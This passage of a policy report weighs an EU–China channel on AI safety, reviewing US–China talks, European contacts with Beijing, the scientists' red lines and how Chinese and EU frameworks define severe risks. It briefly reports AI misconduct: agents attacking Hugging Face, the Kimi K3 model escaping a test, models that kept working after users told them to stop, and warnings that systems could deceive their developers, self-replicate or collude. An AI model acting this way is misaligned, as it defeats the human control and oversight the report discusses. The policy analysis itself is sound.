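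Officials should set dates for the next two meetings, as the trade ministers did in October, and allow either to be held by video. Postponing a meeting is less damaging when another date is already set. It would also be sensible to start the channel a few weeks before or after an expected sanctions package, so that member states do not have to defend both decisions at once.

Each side should choose its representatives by the post they hold, name a deputy for each and pay its own costs. If sanctions hit one institute, another could then take its place without new negotiations. Government agencies should hold the emergency contacts, because the EU is much less likely to sanction a Chinese ministry than a company or a laboratory.

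The experts could begin with published testing methods and open-weight models, which would reduce the legal risk under EU export restrictions and the controls that China proposed in October 2026. China's list would cover 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, according to Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026). The draft exempts AI technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

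The agenda should also leave out sanctions, market access and export licences. Chinese officials would probably raise these topics anyway, and EU officials could refer them to the export control dialogue, which already has the authority to discuss them.

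## Does Washington close the door or open it?

The United States has probably made a modest EU–China channel easier to defend by agreeing in September 2026 to set up its own with Beijing. Washington can put strong pressure on Brussels, but the best-known cases concerned tariffs, telecoms equipment, chips and online platforms. As of early December 2026, the American channel is still mostly a promise, so Europe cannot count on it for warnings.

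### From Geneva to the September agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its technology. Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI safety, credits the Geneva talks with that result. The presidents' statement was narrow and required neither side to disclose anything or accept inspections. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

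The talks restarted under President Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the ministry's spokesman spoke more broadly of developing AI and improving its governance. Neither government's summary of the summit explicitly mentioned the wider competition over technology, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out.

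Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. The first recorded exchange came about four months later, in September, when the two trade teams discussed AI during their economic consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The American team proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

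Xi travelled to Washington a few days later. In a fact sheet issued on 25 September, the White House announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The White House claims that Xi agreed to use the term too, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

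China's first summary was vaguer, with Xi telling Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments had confirmed the incident channel and the November date by 26 September. Two days later, Beijing was calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

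Both governments have given their word on the channel, which makes it the firmest result of the year, but they left its details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would have to tell each other.

Trump also set limits. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on the day Xi left. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Both remarks indicate what kind of EU–China arrangement Washington would dislike.

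### The Shenzhen meeting and what works so far

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges of good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He said the two sides had agreed to establish the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so it was apparently not yet running. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

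Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, but the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship, which might cover both.

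The American account of the summit comes from interviews, and the White House had not yet published a summary when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi wanted to work on "reasonable rules", according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. He told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

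Bessent went further than anyone else, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). That would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to conventional war. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains such an agreement. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but much less specific. European officials should treat the claim as one participant's recollection until Beijing confirms it.

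The table separates what the two governments have announced from what they are known to have done.

| Item | Announcement | Known practice by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | A political pledge with no published way to check it |
| Regular dialogue | Both governments, May and September 2026 | AI discussed at the September trade consultations; no formal November session known |
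| Incident channel | Both governments, September 2026 | No definition of an incident in the September announcements; no use or test known |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, 10 November 2026 | None known |
| Human control of major military actions | Bessent only, after Shenzhen | No written text |

More may be happening than the table shows. The two governments could have named contact points in secret, and they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised by November. Trump and Xi may also take the subject further at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

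Still, past practice gives reason for caution. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalls that the two countries' militaries already had a crisis telephone line when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. The American defence secretary tried to use it, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel adds that both governments may have reasons to hold talks and do nothing more, such as looking responsible or lengthening a list of summit results.

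### Europe outside the room

EU representatives had no seat at any of these meetings. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Trump's trip to Asia raised new questions among American allies about his closeness to Xi and to Russian president Vladimir Putin, who joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London said of the three leaders' attack on international courts that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows that their declaration contains nothing on AI but promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, a subject of interest to Europe.

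The EU could ask Washington for a seat in the US–China AI dialogue, regular briefings, or tolerance of a parallel EU–China channel. A seat is the least realistic request. The Trump administration presents the dialogue as a matter between two leading powers, and including the EU, which has the world's best-known AI law, would add to the fear Kratsios expressed about global governance.

Briefings are more plausible. Olof Skoog of the EEAS could ask for them at the talks on China planned with Washington for December. Such a request would normally be private, so there might be no public record of it. The most useful question would be whether Washington would pass on a Chinese warning that concerned Europe, and how quickly.

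A parallel channel could also begin with one member state. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, proposed in May 2026 that China and the United States extend their nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia. France could easily agree, since it made a similar pledge with Britain and the United States in 2022. But French nuclear weapons are outside the EU's powers, so the statement would not give Brussels a contact in Beijing.

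### How Washington could press Brussels

American governments have several ways to make a European decision on China costly, and recent history offers an example of each.

In July 2025 the EU and the United States agreed on a 15% ceiling for American tariffs on most European goods. Washington could threaten to withdraw those terms to put pressure on the EU. In January 2026 Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, then dropped the threat within days. The dispute did not involve China, but it shows that he will threaten tariffs for aims unrelated to trade. The EU does not always give way, however. In September 2025 Trump urged it to impose tariffs of up to 100% on China and India for buying Russian oil, and it did not.

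After American lobbying, the Dutch government stopped the chip-machine maker ASML from shipping its most advanced equipment to China, and in 2023 it announced limits on some older machines too. In a joint statement with the US in August 2025, the EU said it planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones to prevent leaks to "destinations of concern". Washington could cite that statement to oppose a channel through which Europeans gave Chinese experts unpublished testing tools, but would have more trouble using it to oppose one that only shared a list of telephone numbers.

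In March 2019 the American ambassador in Berlin warned the German government that the United States would share less intelligence if the Chinese company Huawei helped build Germany's 5G network. Germany did not ban Huawei at the time. A similar threat over an AI channel would be awkward, because European governments rely partly on American intelligence to judge who is behind a cyberattack. If the United States carried out the threat, they could lose some of their ability to check what China told them through the channel.

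A US rule issued in January 2025 largely exempted a group of close allies from its limits on advanced chips, but only ten of the EU's 27 members were in that group. The rule also controlled exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In 2026 the European Commission struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but that alone is not evidence of pressure from the US government.

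In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American technology companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital law, and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor speech. If the AI Office hosted talks with China, American critics could describe the talks as two foreign regulators planning together to control American companies.

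None of these cases concerned AI safety talks with China. No EU–China proposal is public, so Washington has had nothing specific to oppose.

Washington would more likely use quiet pressure than start a tariff war over a small technical channel. American officials could tell their European colleagues that they would be more careful about what they shared. American AI companies, with or without encouragement from their government, could become less willing to give European testers early access. The Commission can compel answers under the AI Act, but not the informal help that ENISA and the AI Office also need. Brussels has most reason to fear this kind of pressure, which would be hard to prove.

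### Is a European line redundant?

One argument against a European channel is that it would be redundant, even without American hostility. A line between the United States and China, which have the strongest models, would cover the worst accidents, and Brussels could rely on Washington to keep it informed. Some Chinese experts reason similarly. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, argued in May 2026 that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead the world towards effective AI governance.

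This is largely right for a military crisis. If an AI system in the Taiwan Strait appeared to attack, American and Chinese forces would be the ones close to fighting. Their governments would need to talk to each other immediately, and a call from Beijing to Brussels would add little. The United States would also have much better intelligence about the event than the EU.

The argument is weak for civilian accidents in Europe. Suppose an agent built on a Chinese model got into German hospitals' computers. Washington proposed its alert system for American national security threats, and this would not be one. Chinese officials would have no obvious reason to call Washington, and American officials might know nothing about it. The same is true of a flaw in an open-weight Chinese model that European companies use more than American ones do. The published terms describe a bilateral line and do not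 provide for warnings to third countries.

Even if Washington received a relevant warning, it might not share it with Europe. The warning could concern an accident involving an American company with a commercial interest in keeping it quiet, or China could have provided the information on condition that Washington not pass it on. European officials would then learn of the danger late, without knowing that Washington had already been warned.

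The American channel may not last either. It depends heavily on the relationship between two presidents. Their tariff truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a check on hardliners in Washington. If Trump changed his mind, or China suspended the talks over arms sales to Taiwan, a European channel would give China and the West another way to exchange warnings. It would not be a reliable backup, though, because a serious crisis over Taiwan could close both channels.

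Having two lines also creates the risk that China would give Washington and Brussels different accounts of the same accident, by mistake or on purpose. European and American officials would have to compare notes quickly, and at first they might disagree about what had happened. However, differences between the accounts can also help officials detect a false one.

### Can Washington oppose what it does itself?

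American officials would find it awkward to tell Europeans that talking to China about AI accidents is dangerous, because Bessent has already made the case for it. In his November speech, he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which a European diplomat could quote when proposing an incident line. He also said that the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple" from trade with China, a phrase Commission president Ursula von der Leyen made popular in 2023, when Washington was tougher on China than Europe was.

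That precedent would be most persuasive in the member states. A government in Warsaw or Vilnius that worried about American disapproval could point out that Trump had agreed to the same thing.

Pointing to Trump's own talks with China would be less persuasive in Washington, because large powers often refuse others what they allow themselves. The Trump administration has licensed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, for example, while the Netherlands keeps ASML's best machines out of China. Trump could also object without being inconsistent, because in his own talks he decides what China learns about American models. The AI Office holds information about those models that it obtained from companies under a European law, and he can't control what European officials might accidentally reveal.

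That objection is reasonable, but it concerns the content of the talks. The AI Act already restricts what the Office may pass to a foreign government. If the Commission also excluded all non-public information about American models, Washington could object only to Europeans talking to China at all, and it has given up much of its standing to make that objection.

A European dialogue with China looks ordinary as long as the American one continues. If the American dialogue collapsed in a dispute, a new EU–China channel would look like a reward for Beijing, and hardliners in Congress would say so. Europeans who want a channel therefore have a reason to propose it soon, even though waiting would show them whether the American one works.

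### Would Beijing use a channel to divide the allies?

Critics of EU–China talks also charge, plausibly, that Beijing would use them to separate Europe from the United States. Chinese officials have long urged the EU to show "strategic autonomy", which in practice means distance from Washington. They have a further motive on AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments and technology reviews that the United States defined alone. A European partner that accepted Chinese definitions would help China resist this.

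Beijing could publicise the channel as proof that Europe rejects American "containment", or hint that talks would go better if the Netherlands relaxed its controls on chipmaking machines. A more damaging tactic would be to use the channel to give European officials a reassuring private explanation of a cyberattack while the Americans were gathering evidence against the Chinese state. The allies might then take weeks to agree on who was responsible, and that delay would help the attacker.

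However, China can already try any of this without an AI channel, through its trade talks with the Commission and its embassies in 27 capitals. A channel that dealt only with accidents and tests would also be a poor way to win Europeans over, because it would offer them neither markets nor investment. In 2026, Trump did more than Beijing to make Europeans wonder whether the allies still shared a policy on China.

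The usual reply to the charge is that the EU should consult Washington first. The Commission and the EEAS could inform American officials before approaching Beijing, show them the proposed agenda, and agree with them on which subjects to leave out. Once the channel existed, the EU and the United States could promise to compare any Chinese account of a suspected attack before acting on it. This would counter the most damaging tactic, false reassurance, which works only if its recipients keep it to themselves.

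Consulting Washington has drawbacks too. If Brussels asks for permission, it gives Washington a veto, so it would do better to inform the Americans and invite comments by a fixed date. Chinese officials would also speak less freely if they assumed every word went to American intelligence. The EU could tell Beijing from the start which messages it would share with Washington. It might promise to keep routine technical exchanges to itself and to pass on any warning of an immediate danger to the United States.

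Beijing should be able to accept that last condition, because it would presumably want such a warning to reach Washington anyway. The EU could then ask Washington for the same promise about Chinese warnings that concern Europe. If Washington agreed, part of the redundancy argument would become true; if it refused, Brussels would have a good reason to want its own channel.

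## What have European governments and unofficial talks already managed to discuss with China?

Britain's talks with China on AI, held in Beijing in May 2025, are the best-documented official talks by any European government. The French and Chinese presidents have issued a declaration on AI, and several other EU members have had looser contacts with China. Scientists have discussed catastrophic risk in far more detail than any of these officials, at least in public. As of December 2026, no European contact with China is publicly known to have been used to pass a confidential warning about a frontier model.

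### The British dialogue

The British government wanted China at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. A written answer published by the UK Parliament (2023) said that the summit would address frontier AI risks such as biological or cyber attacks, and that excluding China would not keep the public safe. China sent a vice-minister. In March 2025 Catherine West, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that British officials had been in regular contact with their Chinese counterparts on AI safety since the summit. This is the closest thing in Europe to the working contacts an EU channel would need, although West did not say who the officials were or what they discussed.

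The formal dialogue followed on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, co-chaired it with Chris Jones, a director at the British Foreign Office, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sun brought officials from the state planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration. The British team included officials from the science and technology department, which runs the AI Security Institute.

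The EU could copy this arrangement, in which diplomats chaired and regulators sat beside them, so neither government had to find one agency that matched the other's. Sun would also be a natural counterpart for an EU team, since by July 2026 he was the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

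The published results were limited. The two sides discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI, supported further exchanges and agreed to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The Chinese summary mentions neither dangerous capabilities nor loss of control. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted in its newsletter AI Safety in China that Britain had not yet released its own account. Concordia thought frontier risks might have come up, given Britain's interest in them, but could not confirm it.

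It is unclear whether the two sides have held a second round. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), dated 20 May 2026, describes a dialogue in Beijing "on Wednesday", which fits 2026 but not 2025, when 20 May was a Tuesday. However, the date, the chairs and all the departments match the first round, and Jones has the same job title as in Sun's *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (2025). The MLex item may therefore be a misdated copy of the 2025 announcement. On 2 June 2026 Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper told Wang Yi that Britain was willing to deepen cooperation on AI, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), does not mention a round two weeks earlier.

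AI does not seem to have been a priority when Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited China in January 2026 either. A committee letter published by the UK Parliament lists ten agreements from the trip, on subjects such as food safety and vocational training, but none on AI. *Starmer's visit yields positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) lists a strategic dialogue, a financial dialogue and a trade commission among the meetings promised for that year. If there was no second round on AI, the dialogue lapsed while relations were improving, which suggests that a small AI dialogue can end through neglect as well as through a dispute.

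### France and other EU members

On 6 May 2024, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Paris, he and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. They called for safe and trustworthy AI and supported the UN's work, and China agreed to take part in the AI summit France was preparing. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attended that summit in February 2025, and China signed its closing statement, which Britain and the United States did not. The summit is the best-documented follow-up to the declaration, but it was a large public event, and safety advocates complained that it neglected severe risks.

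Germany's contacts with China have been about data. In June 2024 Volker Wissing, then digital minister, signed a memorandum on cross-border data flows with China's Cyberspace Administration, reportedly without the agreement of other German ministries. The memorandum may have helped German companies, but it did not address dangerous models. The evidence for the Nordic contacts of July 2026 is a Chinese announcement made after Wang Yi's tour.

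| Country | Date and level | Subject | Published result | Later meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | May 2025, senior officials | AI policy and governance | Support for more exchanges | One unconfirmed round in May 2026 |
| France | May 2024, presidents | AI and global governance | Joint declaration | China attended the Paris summit in 2025 |
| Germany | June 2024, digital minister | Data flows | Memorandum | None known on frontier AI |
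| Denmark, Finland, Sweden | July 2026, foreign ministers | General relations, including AI | Promise of more dialogue, by China's account | None known |

### What scientists have agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days at a time, and each meeting ends with a statement. The first took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and later ones were held in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The leading figures include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Many of the European participants came from British institutions such as the University of Oxford.

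In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five "red lines". No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

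These cover most of what a channel on catastrophic risk would have to discuss, and prominent Chinese scientists signed them in their own capital.

At the Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists turned to what governments should do. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, summarises three proposals by Chinese and Western scientists that match the Venice statement. Governments would agree on how to convene their AI safety authorities in an emergency and on a minimum set of preparations. They would set up a framework to stop developers from building or releasing models above certain levels of risk. They would also fund independent research into ways of verifying developers' safety claims. Singer thought these steps suited governments that distrust each other, because they were unlikely to improve China's offensive capabilities or reveal Western ones. In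 Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists warned that some existing systems could deceive their developers.

No government is known to have adopted the red lines. Some official texts now resemble them, including China's latest safety framework and the EU's Code of Practice. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. But by then experts in many countries were making the same points, so the dialogues may have had little influence on these texts. The US–China incident channel is also close to the first Venice proposal, but neither government has credited the scientists.

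AI agents arguably crossed the fourth red line when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether they had, and no government is known to have cited the red line in its response.

### How European are the expert talks?

Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel, who does not break the figure down. In spring 2024, Concordia had counted eight since 2022, including Track 1.5 talks, and only two focused on the safety and governance of frontier AI. The 12 therefore probably include many on other AI subjects. It is also unclear how many involved the EU, since "the West" includes the United States and Britain.

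Peking University's *UK–China Think Tank Dialogue on Cybersecurity 2026 Was Successfully Held* (2026) describes two days of talks in January with Britain's Royal United Services Institute on the more familiar dangers of ransomware and cross-border cybercrime.

Max Stauffer of the Simon Institute, a Swiss think tank, made the clearest call for Europeans and Chinese to share incident information. According to *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (富, 2026), he argued at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that China and Europe should exchange more data on attacks by groups of AI agents. Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said his talks with Chinese colleagues covered independent testing before release and ways to verify the results. He hopes to bring more of them to a summit in Geneva in June. Both men speak for private organisations,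 and the report comes from Chinese state media, which had a reason to pick out Europeans who wanted closer ties.

People who have negotiated with Beijing tend to expect less progress than participants in unofficial talks. Kimmel polled seven former American officials and six participants in Track II talks about twelve possible topics for a US–China dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The poll is very weak evidence because it covered only thirteen people, found largely through one diplomat's contacts, but it suggests that agreement among scientists may not predict what officials will accept.

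Some other contacts were not talks on severe risk, but they at least let officials know whom to write to if they want to arrange a technical meeting. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee on AI, spoke at a standards forum in Shanghai in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC (2026) reported. The same month, the Mission of China to the EU invited Yu Xiaohui to lecture in Brussels on Chinese AI policy. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to CnAISDA. More than 150 people attended, including officials from the Commission and the European Council, and could ask him questions.

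### The Hangzhou Round Table

The EU–China Round Table has more official origins than the expert meetings. The two sides set it up in 2007 after a decision by an EU–China summit, according to *20th meeting of the EU-China Round Table* from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC). The EESC represents employers, workers and civil society groups, and its partner in the Round Table is the China Economic and Social Council.

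AI is a new subject for the EU-China Round Table. Its December 2024 meeting covered recycling and sustainable development, according to the EESC's *19th meeting of the EU-China Round Table*, and its June 2025 meeting in Madrid covered infrastructure and climate finance. When 37 delegates met in Hangzhou on 14 September 2026, "human-centred AI" was one of three topics, alongside poverty and trade, Xinhua reported.

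Most of the discussion was about jobs and society. The Chinese state portal's report, *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung*, quotes Lu Yi of the Chinese council, who wanted better social protection for workers displaced by AI. Miao Wei, a member of China's top political advisory body, asked for more research on safety risks and for police cooperation against crimes involving AI. Denis Jeambrun, a French trade unionist, suggested working together on robotics and chip production. This would have been awkward in official talks because European governments restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

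Only one reported remark came close to addressing catastrophic risk. Luka Bogdan, from the EESC's civil society group, said that if AI got out of control, the consequences would be incalculable and very hard to manage. He proposed better education, stronger protection for workers and policies centred on people, but not that governments test models together or warn each other of accidents. The report records no reply from the Chinese delegates. The Hangzhou meeting is good evidence that Europeans can raise loss of control politely in China, but it does not show any agreement on the subject.

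### Will officials share information or change what they do?

European and Chinese participants can evidently talk about AI safety, and Chinese scientists will sign specific statements about weapons and loss of control. It is much less certain that the Chinese government would tell Europeans about an accident or change its behaviour after making a promise.

The record on cybersecurity is discouraging. In September 2015 China and the United States agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Britain obtained a similar promise from China the next month. In December 2018 the British government accused hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security of stealing commercial secrets, and said this went against China's 2015 commitments.

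A promise to report accidents would be somewhat easier to check, because European officials would not need to establish what anyone had intended. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an agent and the story came out a month later, they would know whether China had told them. But they would not learn about accidents that stayed secret, which are the ones a reluctant government would leave out.

Europeans have not shown that they would share much either. The AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 could escape from a test, and Britain's contacts with China might have been useful for sharing exactly this kind of finding. Neither government is known to have said whether Britain had warned China before the result became public.

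### Do national talks help Brussels or bypass it?

National governments can try things that would be difficult for the EU, because they do not need to brief 26 others before each meeting and some have intelligence services that could judge whether a Chinese account of an attack was true. Singer wanted Britain to be a bridge between Washington and Beijing on severe AI risks. A British or French dialogue could similarly help Brussels by showing which officials China sends and which questions they refuse to answer.

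The case against national talks is that Beijing can choose the partners it likes. *UK's Keir Starmer visits China as Beijing courts US allies* (Mazumdaru and Hallam, 2026) reported that Starmer was "the latest in a string of European leaders" to visit China and that the German chancellor was due soon after. Each leader had trade to discuss and reason to want a friendly reception. China has organised Europeans into separate groups before. From 2012 it held regular summits with central and eastern European countries, most of them EU members, which critics in Brussels saw as an attempt to divide the Union. Lithuania left that group in 2021, and Estonia and Latvia followed a year later.

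The French declaration is a milder example. The text on AI was between France and China alone, even though the EU was about to adopt the AI Act and Ursula von der Leyen was in Paris for a three-way meeting with Macron and Xi on the day the declaration was published.

National talks have probably done Brussels little harm so far, because they have produced too little to replace an EU channel. Beijing also offered the EU practical cooperation on AI at the July 2025 summit, so it has not shut Brussels out. The danger would be greater if one member state set up a working channel with China. Beijing might expect that government to keep quiet about a warning it received, even if the warning concerned a flaw in an open-weight model that could affect hospitals and power companies in every EU country. China could also suggest that the channel made talks with the Commission unnecessary, and so avoid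 the only European body that can fine Chinese developers.

Article 32 of the Treaty on European Union already requires member states to consult each other before they make an international commitment that could affect the Union's interests. A government that wanted AI talks with China could show the Commission and the EEAS its agenda beforehand and report to them afterwards. It should also tell Beijing at the start that it will pass urgent warnings to the rest of the EU. National computer emergency teams already exchange technical alerts through an EU network and could distribute these warnings within hours.

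Britain has no such duty, but it may be the most useful government for the Commission to consult. The Commission could ask how often British officials have spoken to Sun Xiaobo's team since 2025, and whether anyone in Beijing has ever answered a question about a particular model.

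## What minimal agenda could both sides accept?

The EU and China could probably accept a first agenda that included a list of emergency contacts and an exchange of test results on AI models that anyone can download. To use the contacts, they would also need to agree on a short description of a serious incident. Talks on misuse could begin with biology, where the two sides have fewer accusations against each other. A statement on human control would be the easiest text to agree on but would change the least. These are judgements, since neither side has published a proposal.

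### Four conditions for an item

An item suits a first agenda if it meets these conditions:

- Both sides gain from it, even if they gain different things.
- Officials can discuss it without revealing much sensitive knowledge.
- The EU has the legal power to discuss it.
- It does not depend on settling a trade dispute or lifting sanctions.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that Washington take a similarly modest approach. They want government experts to share information and methods regularly, without either side making concessions in return for action by the other. They call this "parallel" work, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Each government reduces a risk for its own reasons and tells the other how. Without a bargain, the cooperation is less likely to be disrupted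 by a dispute over cars or chemicals.

In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out conditions for China's AI talks with Washington, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She does not speak for her government. She called for reciprocity, a limited scope and openness to developing countries, and warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. A European agenda made up only of questions about Chinese models would not meet her condition of reciprocity.

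### Shared definitions of severe risks

The EU's Code of Practice names only four risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), an American organisation that tests AI models, defines such categories in a sample safety framework for developers. Its definition of cyber offence includes making large attacks much easier for newcomers.

China's official list is much longer. It comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and "derivative" risks to society such as job losses. It also grades risks on a five-level scale, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has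 spread, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. In that version, TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommended that developers keep such material out of their training data. It also suggested "circuit breakers" that would let people stop a system in extreme situations.

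Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that kept working after users told them to stop, and calls for work on common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. A Chinese official could cite that call as authority for discussing those risks with Europeans.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 that is closer to the European approach. Under it, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and compares the results with a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, and a "red line" that the model must not cross. The accompanying test report covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication and collusion between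 models.

| | EU Code of Practice | TC260's frameworks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | Biological and chemical | Real |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, including attacks that agents start themselves | Yes | Real |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, with much attention to agents | Yes, as several separate dangers | Mostly real |
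| Manipulation | Distorting beliefs or behaviour on a large scale | Mainly illegal or politically harmful content | Persuasion and manipulation | False with TC260 |
| Legal force | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Guidance | None | |

Guidance can still matter in China. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn such texts into binding standards much faster than American officials do. China has already begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

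Some shared words hide a disagreement:

- On manipulation, TC260's concerns include threats to the state's ideological security and "cognitive warfare", as OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points out. A joint definition could put a European label on Chinese censorship.
- In version 2.0 TC260 also used "loss of control" for weapons knowledge that spreads to the wrong people, which Europeans would call misuse.
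- Under supply-chain security, TC260 counts foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI.
- "Secure and controllable", a favourite phrase of Chinese leaders, can mean protecting users or protecting domestic technology from foreigners, as Kimmel warns.

European officials would object that a common text might dilute the AI Act, whose definitions they have no power to change in talks. Chinese officials would object that the EU is exporting its compliance rules, and that an agenda of four risks leaves out jobs, development and American chip controls.

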